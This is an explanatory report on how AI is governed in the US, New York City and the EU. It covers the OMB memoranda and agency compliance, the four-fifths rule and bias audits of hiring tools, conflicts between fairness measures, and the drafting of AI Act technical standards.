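Much of the OMB memorandum's wording comes from the Blueprint. In both texts, testing conditions "should mirror as closely as possible" those of deployment, and testing should follow the field's best practices where they exist. But OMB dropped the rule that a system must at least match the people it replaces. Instead, the agency had to show that the AI would "achieve its expected benefits" and that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Because the agency itself defines the expected benefits, it also sets the standard its system has to meet.

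The memorandum mostly omitted the Blueprint's data privacy principle. Friedler and Selbst report anecdotally that some officials think the Privacy Act of 1974 already does everything necessary, and they add that a different part of OMB handles privacy. The gap has outlasted the memorandum. In a 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that OMB give agencies examples of known privacy risks from AI.

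An agency had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year for a particular use. The agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies had to report waivers and decisions about scope to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of them.

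Agencies began unevenly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, reviewed 31 agencies' compliance plans in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (2024). Only one of its five findings was positive, that agencies widely used NIST's framework. Friedler and Selbst compared what two departments reported after the 2024 election. Veterans Affairs had 145 safety- or rights-impacting uses and took extensions for nearly all of them, but it assessed the rest carefully. For a model that predicts suicide risk, it warned that clinicians might over-rely on the score and acknowledged that the model's performance was degrading. The Department of Justice had 140 such uses and took no extensions, so it would look better on deadlines alone. But it entered "None" under key risks for every system it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunshot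 detector with well-known problems of false alerts.

### What changed in April 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 and ordered OMB to revise the memorandum. OMB issued the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), on 3 April 2025. It merges the two categories into one, high-impact AI, and sets seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. Agencies must still stop using high-impact AI that falls short of these practices. The table compares the three texts on the points that matter most to people affected by the AI.

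| | Blueprint (2022) | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nobody | Federal agencies, with exemptions for intelligence and national security | The same |
| Kind of system | Any automated system | AI, without software that only follows human-written rules | The same |
| Role in the decision | Could meaningfully affect people | Principal basis | Principal basis |
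| Listed uses | Examples only | Presumed in scope if the AI significantly influences the outcome | Presumed in scope only if the AI is a principal basis |
| Discrimination | Assess equity and test for disparities | Find significant disparities and reduce harmful ones | Monitor for possible breaches of civil rights law, with "appropriate mitigations" |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Yes, with an explanation | Yes | No |
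| Opt-out | Where appropriate | Where practicable, except in fraud detection, cybersecurity and criminal investigation | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Human review | Yes | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| If the system falls short | Consider not deploying it | Stop using it | Stop using it |

Friedler and Selbst were struck by how much of the earlier text survived, and they are right about its structure. The definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the inventories and the duty to stop all remain. OMB also added a useful requirement that the official who accepts the risk of a high-impact use sign for it, which makes a particular person answerable. But Friedler and Selbst also describe a retreat from addressing discrimination. The words "equity" and "bias" disappeared, and they read the vaguer duty to mitigate as an intentional weakening, at a time when the administration had also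 rejected disparate-impact law. They are less sure about other cuts, since the new text is a third shorter and some of the missing language was repetitive.

Most internal agency procedures survived, but few of the entitlements that individuals could have used did. The right to appeal remains, but without notice a claimant may never learn that there was an AI decision to appeal. Agencies also no longer have to consult affected communities; they only have to give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate.

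M-25-21 narrowed the scope further. OMB still lists presumed uses, including fraud detection, but a listed use now counts only when the AI is already a principal basis for the decision. The presumption used to cover systems that the definition might miss, such as a fraud score that an investigator reads alongside other evidence, but now it only repeats the definition's test. To take a listed system out of scope, an official must send written documentation to the Chief AI Officer, and OMB can see it on request. OMB also removed several uses from the list, including election infrastructure, emotion detection, child protection and most education uses, though the definition still covers AI that decides access to education.

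OMB also exempted pilot programs of limited scale and duration. The Chief AI Officer has to certify each pilot, and agencies should still apply the practices "where practicable". The exemption does not define how large a pilot may be or how long it may last.

OMB gave agencies 365 days to document the practices. A system that Veterans Affairs had put under an extension in December 2024 could therefore run for sixteen months past the original deadline before the duty to stop applied.

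### The deadline of 3 April 2026

There were signs of weak compliance before the new deadline. Agencies had to publish compliance plans by 30 September 2025. *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), from the government technology news site FedScoop, found about 20. Nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor the AI strategy that was also due. Agencies also used different methods to decide what was high-impact. The Department of Energy had set up a working group with a checklist, while the Department of Transportation had a review committee and a central database.

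After the deadline passed, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies. The results below come from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | High-impact uses | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Completed all nine compliance fields for each; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance; paused or discontinued anything below standard |
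| NASA | 1 | Reported safeguards in place, but listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Met some requirements; gave no information on appeals for either use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met every requirement; reclassified a records system as not high-impact |
| Energy | No deployed uses left | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
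| General Services Administration | Not stated | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No update | Had published no updated inventory and did not respond |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses at all.

An agency can reclassify a system without trying to evade the rules. The two systems the Department of Energy reclassified were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a general office assistant is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The department also had one of the few waivers in use, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. But that tool was already classed as not high-impact, so it needed no waiver. Some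 officials seem to have been unsure which rules applied to them.

Homeland Security, which had more than 50 high-impact uses, published its update in late July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new entries with those from January. The department said it downgraded a visa database with facial recognition because officers used it as a search function and its output was not a principal basis for any decision. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading a second system, a mobile identity tool for travellers, and erased the safeguards it had previously described.

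Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" status, although the department had said it began operating in September 2025. The agency deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". If the tool qualifies as a pilot, the agency no longer has to complete those safeguards. The agency's translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, but the public inventory still listed it as not yet deployed.

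Immigration and Customs Enforcement retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while an immigration case was pending. It also retired a résumé-screening tool that had been in use only since January. The duty to stop in M-25-21 may not have been the reason, because the department didn't say why it retired them. Neither of FedScoop's two reports on the deadline describes OMB ordering an agency to stop using a system.

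The government-wide figures are worse than those from Veterans Affairs. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory that OMB consolidated. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' tally of OMB's data file, counts 3,611 uses in total across 41 agencies. For each required safeguard, agencies left the entry blank for about 71 per cent of the high-impact systems. Only 16 systems had an established appeal process, and another 78 had one in progress.

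A blank doesn't prove that an agency did nothing, and the 445 include systems not yet deployed, to which the deadline didn't apply. Agencies also kept correcting their inventories, so the consolidated file may understate what they had done by the summer. Agencies decided that a further 110 systems were not high-impact, although their uses were presumed to be, and this number is easier to interpret.

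Justice classed 140 of its 240 AI uses (58 per cent) as safety- or rights-impacting in its 2024 inventory, and 114 of 314 (36 per cent) as high-impact in its 2025 inventory. The share at Veterans Affairs fell only from 63 to 59 per cent. Justice may have added mostly low-stakes tools, or it may have applied the narrower presumption more freely, but the totals don't show which.

Whether an agency classifies a use as high-impact also affects what the public can see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify their use of common commercial products in bulk, but required them to list each high-impact use individually. An agency that decides its use of a common commercial product isn't high-impact may therefore avoid both the safeguards and the individual entry that would let outsiders question the decision.

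The inventories had been unreliable for years. In an earlier audit of 23 civilian agencies, GAO told 15 of them to add missing information to their inventories and make the data follow federal guidance.

### Intermediate instruments

Friedler and Selbst see the memoranda as examples of an "intermediate instrument", a type of document that any large organisation needs if it wants to apply the same principles to very different work. An executive order is too general to act on, and nobody could write a separate policy for each of the government's thousands of AI uses, which range from spotting invasive bullfrogs to estimating suicide risk. An intermediate instrument has to be specific enough for an agency to follow and general enough to fit all these uses.

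Friedler and Selbst argue that the memoranda mostly regulate procedure rather than results because OMB has one technology office for the whole government. Its staff can check whether somebody tested a medical model, but they can't judge whether it is accurate enough. The agency that employs the doctors decides what counts as a good result. Friedler and Selbst also see the structure's survival under Trump as a sign that it is needed, whatever an administration thinks of equity. They concede that the two statutes and some returning officials partly explain its survival.

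The argument is persuasive about why such documents exist but weaker as a defence of these two. Deferring to agencies meant that Justice could write "None", Veterans Affairs could write pages, and either answer completed the form. The paper accepts that compliance will vary and that the memoranda depend on each administration's willingness to enforce its own rules.

Canada chose a different middle layer. Under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department fills in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the answers produce a score. As Friedler and Selbst describe it, the process has four steps:

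1. The department answers questions about the use, such as how high the stakes are, whether the decision concerns health or employment, what the system can do, and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. Many questions have a box for an explanation, which doesn't affect the score.
2. It answers two pages of questions about what it has done to reduce the risks, and good answers lower the score.
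3. The score puts the system in one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for peer review, notice, human oversight and explanation.
4. The level also determines who must approve the system: an assistant deputy minister at levels I and II, the head of the department at level III, and the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, at level IV.

The department then publishes the assessment. A Canadian official who wants less scrutiny has to change an answer on a public form, whereas an American official has to conclude that the output isn't a principal basis for a decision. The Canadian method also grades systems by risk, so a moderately risky system still gets some safeguards, while a US system that falls just below high-impact isn't subject to any of the minimum practices.

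But with a score, good marks for mitigation can offset a serious risk and move a system down a level, which the American list of compulsory practices doesn't permit. According to Friedler and Selbst, the only firm barrier to deployment in Canada is the need for the right official's approval. They compare only the two designs, without evidence on how faithfully Canadian departments answer the questions, and they don't say which approach is better.

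### What an affected person can do

Like the Blueprint, M-25-21 gives members of the public nothing to enforce. OMB wrote in a footnote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Agencies answer to OMB, which can ask for documents and hold accountability reviews. GAO can investigate and make recommendations. Neither memorandum provides for fines or compensation when an agency breaches it.

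The statutes require agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036 and to keep inventories, whoever is president. But Congress left the minimum practices to OMB, which rewrote them within 13 months of issuing them.

Someone whose housing benefit stops because of a fraud score keeps any rights she has under other laws, such as a statutory appeal or a civil rights claim. M-25-21 lets the agency use an existing appeals process to meet its duty to offer human review, and she can argue there that her claim was honest. If the agency never tested the scoring software, M-25-21 requires the agency to stop using it but gives her no way to enforce that requirement.

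## Choosing a measure and a threshold: the case of discrimination

In its 2024 memorandum, OMB told US agencies to look for significant disparities between demographic groups but did not define how large a disparity must be to count as significant. Most charters don't set a threshold either. Nearly all of them promise fairness, and regulators have turned that promise into a number more often than any other promise. They usually start from a number in American employment law of the 1970s.

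### The four-fifths rule

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get through a stage of hiring. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The women in the medical school example had an impact ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination.

The rule grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power had required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The Court held that Title VII prohibits such a practice even if the employer meant no harm. Lawyers call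 this disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, which is intentional.

Agencies then needed a way to recognise disparate impact. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures together with the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission. These guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. According to *Auditing the Audits*, a study of bias audits in New York by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

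Under the guidelines, a low ratio starts an inquiry, and the employer must then validate the procedure by producing evidence that it is related to the job. The evidence can show that high scorers later perform better, that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for typists, or that the test measures a trait the job requires. Validation is laborious. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion hostile to the guidelines, counted between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the validation method.

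A lawsuit follows a similar path, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

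So the impact ratio bears only on step 1, and it is a crude measure even there. If 20 men and 20 women apply and 10 men pass, the women's ratio is 0.80 when 8 women pass and 0.70 when 7 do, so one applicant can move it below the 0.80 line. The ratio also depends on whether it compares pass rates or rejection rates. A tool that passes 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women has a ratio of 0.83, which is above the line, but it rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

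### New York City's calculation

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) made the impact ratio compulsory for hiring software. Employers may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit. The law requires the auditor to test for disparate impact, and the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation.

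For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor must:

1. calculate the selection rate for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, using the categories of the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC;
2. divide each rate by the highest rate to get the impact ratios;
3. repeat both steps for combinations, such as Black women or Asian men;
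4. state how many people the calculation leaves out because their sex or race is unknown.

Some tools only score applicants and the employer decides how to use the scores, so the auditor has no selections to count. The auditor instead finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each category's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above that median. A category's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category.

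The department illustrates this with software that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". These are some of its results.

| Category | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino women | 12 | 50% | 0.67 |
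| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

Checking combinations of sex and ethnicity reveals a gap that checking each separately misses. Women as a whole pass the four-fifths rule and Hispanic applicants have the best rate of any ethnic group, but Hispanic women have a much lower rate than Hispanic men.

The median is a harder choice to defend, since few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 250 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. Now suppose the employer interviews only the top 50, of whom 40 are men and 10 are women. The selection rates are 8 and 2 per cent, so the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.25, which the rule does not require an auditor to calculate.

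Small groups cause a different problem, because one person's score can change another group's ratio. An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason and still reports the category's numbers. With 168 applicants, 2 per cent is between three and four people, so a category of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men stays in the example. Three of the four scored above the median, tying with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had also scored above it, their rate would have been 100 per cent, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to about 0.75 without any change in their own scores. In a larger audit, the 2 per cent rule can exclude more people. In the department's other example, which has about 2,570 applicants, an auditor could omit 32 Native Hawaiian or Pacific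 Islander women.

The city did not set a pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.33 has complied once it has published the number. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its answers to common questions, the department confirms that the law requires no specific action on the results and refers employers to other anti-discrimination laws. The city adopted the first step of the Title VII test but left out the steps that decide whether a disparity is lawful, relying partly on publication instead. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, the theory was that publication would help applicants make informed choices and make employers want fairer tools.

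### One tool, two employers

Most employers rent hiring software from a vendor, which may hold data from all its customers. The city's rules let several employers rely on one audit of their combined data. Suppose employers X and Y use the same tool.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 60 of 200 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Employer Y | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1.00 |
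| Pooled | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 315 of 1,100 (28.6%) | 0.95 |

Women at X are selected at half the rate of men. If men and women had equal chances there, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such rounds of hiring. But Y has so many more applicants that the pooled ratio is 0.95, which X can post on its website.

X may rely on the pooled audit if it has given the auditor the data from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool before. The first condition doesn't work as a safeguard, because X's data go into the total and nobody has to report them separately. The department gives the example of an employer with three years of statistically significant data, which may still choose the pooled audit if it hands those data over. The only thing it may not do is use test data, meaning data that don't come from real use of the tool. The employers in the pool don't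 have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

There is a reasonable case for pooling. A firm that hires twelve people a year can't produce a meaningful ratio, and a new customer has no history. The pooled ratio also shows how the tool performs across the vendor's customers, which is useful to know. But an applicant to X wants to know how it performs at X, where the cut-off score, the job and the applicants may all be different. The summary must include an explanation of the data's source, so a careful reader could learn that the 0.95 covers several employers, but not that X is the problem. The city could have required each employer with enough data to publish its own ratio beside the pooled one.

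The amount of data an audit needs is also unsettled. The rules refer to a "statistically significant bias audit", but the department has set no standard for significance and leaves the judgement to the auditor.

### What the ratio leaves out

The city measures only race, ethnicity and sex, because those are the categories on the EEO-1. Gerchick and colleagues note that the law left out age, disability and pregnancy, all long-standing grounds of discrimination in hiring. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, according to *Null Compliance*. A New York bias audit could have missed this discrimination because it doesn't measure age.

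Disability would be hard to add to the formula. Many applicants don't disclose a disability, and disabilities vary widely. A tool that analyses speech might fail a man who stammers but treat a wheelchair user like anyone else, and a single rate for "disabled applicants" would combine their results. A procedure for requesting a different assessment probably protects disabled applicants better than a ratio. The city requires employers to tell applicants how to request one, but employers don't have to provide it unless another law requires it.

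Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 180 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.90. Another 400 applicants left the question blank, and the tool selected 100 of them. If those 400 were half men and half women, and the tool selected 80 of the men and 20 of the women, the true totals are 280 of 700 men and 200 of 700 women, a ratio of 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often bring the published results in New York below four-fifths in this way. The city doesn't let auditors guess the missing answers from names or other clues. This avoids one source of error, but the summary then shows only how many applicants left the question blank.

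The audit also covers one tool at one stage. If a résumé screener and a video assessment each have a ratio of 0.85 for the same group, both pass the four-fifths rule, but the ratio across the two stages is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, which fails. The 1978 guidelines require validation when the total selection process has an adverse impact, so they would cover this case. Software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply is exempt from the city's law, even though it can determine who applies.

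The audit's most basic omission is that it doesn't test whether the tool works. Given enough applicants, a program that picked them by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1.00 and do very well in the audit. So would one that rejected the best candidates of every group at the same rate. The guidelines require an employer with a low ratio to look for evidence that the tool is linked to the job, but the New York rules don't require this of anyone, whatever the ratio.

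### Why the measures conflict

Adding more checks to a rule, such as whether the tool is equally accurate for every group, won't necessarily make it better. Accuracy has several meanings, and in most cases a tool can't be equally accurate for every group in all of these senses at once.

Take a hiring tool and suppose, for the moment, that we know which applicants would do the job well. Four quantities describe how the tool treats a group:

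- the base rate, b: the share of the group's applicants who are suitable;
- the precision, v: the share of those selected who are suitable;
- the miss rate, m: the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects;
- the false-positive rate, f: the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects.

If the group has N applicants, bN of them are suitable, and the tool selects bN(1 − m) of these. They make up a share v of everyone selected, so the tool selects bN(1 − m)/v people in all. The unsuitable people among them number

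bN(1 − m)/v − bN(1 − m) = bN(1 − m)(1 − v)/v

The group has (1 − b)N unsuitable applicants, and dividing by that gives the false-positive rate:

f = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The base rate, precision and miss rate together determine the false-positive rate. If two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same precision and miss rate for both, their false-positive rates must differ. The example below uses a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3.

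| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable | 500 (b = 0.5) | 300 (b = 0.3) |
| Suitable and selected | 350 | 210 |
| Selected in all | 500 | 300 |
| Unsuitable but selected | 150 | 90 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 90/700 = 0.13 |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to be selected as one from group B. In hiring this error benefits the applicant, but the same formula applies to software that flags benefit fraud, where "suitable" becomes "fraudulent" and a false positive is an honest claimant whose payment stops. With the same numbers, the tool would flag 30 per cent of honest claimants in group A and 13 per cent in group B. The agency could still truthfully say that 70 per cent of its flags are correct in each group.

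*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), which compares fairness research with EU law, credits Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) with finding that such measures are incompatible. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool never makes a mistake.

The impact ratio adds another conflict. The tool selects 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.60, so it fails the four-fifths rule even though its precision and miss rate are the same for both groups. A perfect tool would also fail, because it would select exactly the 500 and 300 suitable people. To reach 0.80, the tool would have to select 400 people from group B. To keep its precision at 0.7, it would have to find 280 of the 300 suitable applicants in that group. Its miss rate would then be 0.07 in group B, against 0.30 in group A.

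The choice of measure depends largely on whether one trusts the base rates, which depend on how someone has defined a suitable candidate. Zuiderveen Borgesius shows how this definition can go wrong. A company might define a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic or train delays will make them late more often, and the definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the work better. Precision and miss rates based on this definition would not reveal the problem. The impact ratio would, because it ignores suitability. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a biased tool from an accurate one that reflects a real difference in, say, who holds a nursing qualification.

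Another reason regulators have favoured the impact ratio in hiring is that employers can calculate it. They know who applied and who got through, but they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so they can't calculate a miss rate. A benefits agency can, if its caseworkers investigate a random sample of claims, so the best measure for one sector may be impossible to compute in another.

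If a rule requires fairness without naming a measure, the company can pick the one that makes its product look fairest. Meding calls this "fairness hacking". New York at least prevented this by prescribing the formula.

### Whether a formula can apply discrimination law

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) examines EU discrimination law. The law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate means.

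Wachter and colleagues argue that each part of the test for indirect discrimination requires a judgement that depends on the case. A court has to decide whom to compare with whom, how large the disadvantage must be, what evidence is sufficient, and whether the employer's reason is good enough. European judges have settled these questions case by case, without an equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength. A developer who builds one fairness measure and one threshold into a system decides in advance questions that the law leaves to judges. Meding similarly describes fundamental rights in the EU as neither absolute nor quantifiable, and notes that courts have to balance them against each other.

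"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" proposes its own measure, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for courts to interpret. It compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. At employer X, women are 85 of the 225 people rejected (38 per cent) and 15 of the 75 accepted (20 per cent). A judge could see that this difference needs explaining, and then hear X's explanation.

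This concedes a good deal to the other side. The verdict is hard to automate, but a rule can leave it to people and still require the measurement. The 1978 guidelines do roughly that, since a ratio below 0.80 obliges the employer to produce evidence but doesn't by itself make the employer liable.

The case-by-case approach also has a timing problem. A court sees a tool only after a rejected applicant has suspected the reason and sued, by which time the tool may have screened a hundred thousand people. Developers need a test they can run before release, and if the law gives them none, they will choose their own. The argument for judging case by case is weaker for direct discrimination, which requires no intent in EU law, as Meding notes, and leaves far less to balance. If changing only the applicant's sex lowered the score, that would come close to settling whether the tool discriminates directly.

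Wachter and colleagues are more persuasive about the drawbacks of a fixed threshold. A company with a ratio of 0.81 has little reason to investigate, even if the disparity comes from an irrelevant question that it could easily delete. A company at 0.75 may have a good justification. EU courts also leave open some matters that New York fixed by rule. For example, every New York audit has to measure intersectional discrimination, such as discrimination against Asian women in particular, but it is still unsettled whether the European Court of Justice recognises it. The EU AI Act, which covers recruitment software, has left much of this to technical standards, and Meding expects those standards to clarify some of its provisions.

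### The federal government turns against disparate impact

A threshold also depends on the law behind it, and in 2025 and 2026 the US government has been dismantling the federal law behind the four-fifths rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*). The Justice Department later summarised the order's objection as being that disparate-impact liability presumes unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In December 2025 the department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money.

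On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, concluded that the 1978 employment guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race to equalise them, and the government may not pressure employers into doing what it is forbidden to do itself. The opinion cites New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, because the department lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

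The opinion then rereads each of the three steps in the employer's favour:

| Step | Under the 1978 guidelines or the statute's usual reading | Under the 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Employer whose overall process has an impact must look for the part responsible | The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the impact |
| Justification | Employer validates the procedure | Procedure is presumed job-related; the employer needs only a rational business purpose |
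| Alternative | Employer loses if it refuses an equally effective option with less impact | The same, but the person suing loses if cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

Statistics remain admissible as evidence that an employer intended to discriminate. But if this reading prevails, a ratio of 0.50 would seldom lead to liability, because employer X could say that screening software is a rational way to handle a large number of applications. The opinion does not extend to age discrimination, since the Constitution treats age differently from race.

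The opinion's concern about incentives is serious for anyone setting a pass mark, because the easiest way to raise an impact ratio is to adjust scores by group, which is disparate treatment. But measuring ratios isn't necessarily harmful, since an employer can also respond by dropping a requirement unrelated to the job, which was the point in *Griggs*. The opinion also cannot repeal a statute. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that Title VII still contains the disparate-impact test and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use it. Employers may even miss the guidelines, which gave them an accepted method of proving that a test was job-related.

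The EEOC nevertheless planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change to take effect in January 2027. By October it had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep the records needed to analyse hiring by race and sex.

On 21 July 2026 the commission also voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1 form, which private employers with at least 100 workers have had to file every year since 1966. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, thinks the form may encourage employers to discriminate. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, said that losing it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The law firm Seyfarth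 points out that the vote alone doesn't end the requirement, because the proposal must first go through public comment.

New York's rules define every bias audit category by reference to that form. If the EEOC abolishes it, the city will have to write its own list of categories or argue that its law refers to the form as it used to be. Employers with no federal report to file would also have less reason to ask applicants for their race and sex, and the audits would probably count more people as "unknown".

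## Writing the technical standards: the EU AI Act and the standards committees

New York City wrote its bias formula into its own rules, but the European Union left that kind of detail to private standards bodies. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, puts most of its duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside certification, such as many medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control.

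A provider whose system is on the Annex III list may decide that the system poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. It must then write down its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. An American agency that takes a listed use out of scope must also document its reasons, but only for officials.

### From legal requirement to harmonised standard

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. Under Article 15, for example, a system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, when legislators began to confine themselves to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards. For AI, the route has five steps:

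1. The Commission, the EU's executive, sends a formal request to one of the recognised European standards organisations. It chose CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. It sent request M/593 in 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and replaced it with M/613 in 2025.
2. A committee drafts the standards. CEN and CENELEC had set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI in June 2021.
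3. The national standards bodies put each draft out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and against its own request.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard is then a harmonised standard with legal effect.

That effect is a presumption of conformity. If a provider follows a cited standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses its own method has to justify it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of evidence. As the benefits-fraud example showed, that burden can decide whether a tool passes.

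The presumption matters more because few providers will face an outside examiner before they sell. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) explains that self-certification is enough for the Annex III uses apart from remote biometric identification. Even for biometrics, a provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose to assess itself. After a sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents and even source code, order corrections, take a system off the market and impose fines.

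In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law even though private bodies write them, and that the Commission has to monitor how those bodies do so.

### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21. Outsiders can't easily find out whom those experts work for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each one. Under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, participants who use what they heard in a meeting also may not reveal who said it, or that person's employer, without consent.

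In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the standards and that the Commission was letting this happen. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents made public, and consultants to declare their clients.

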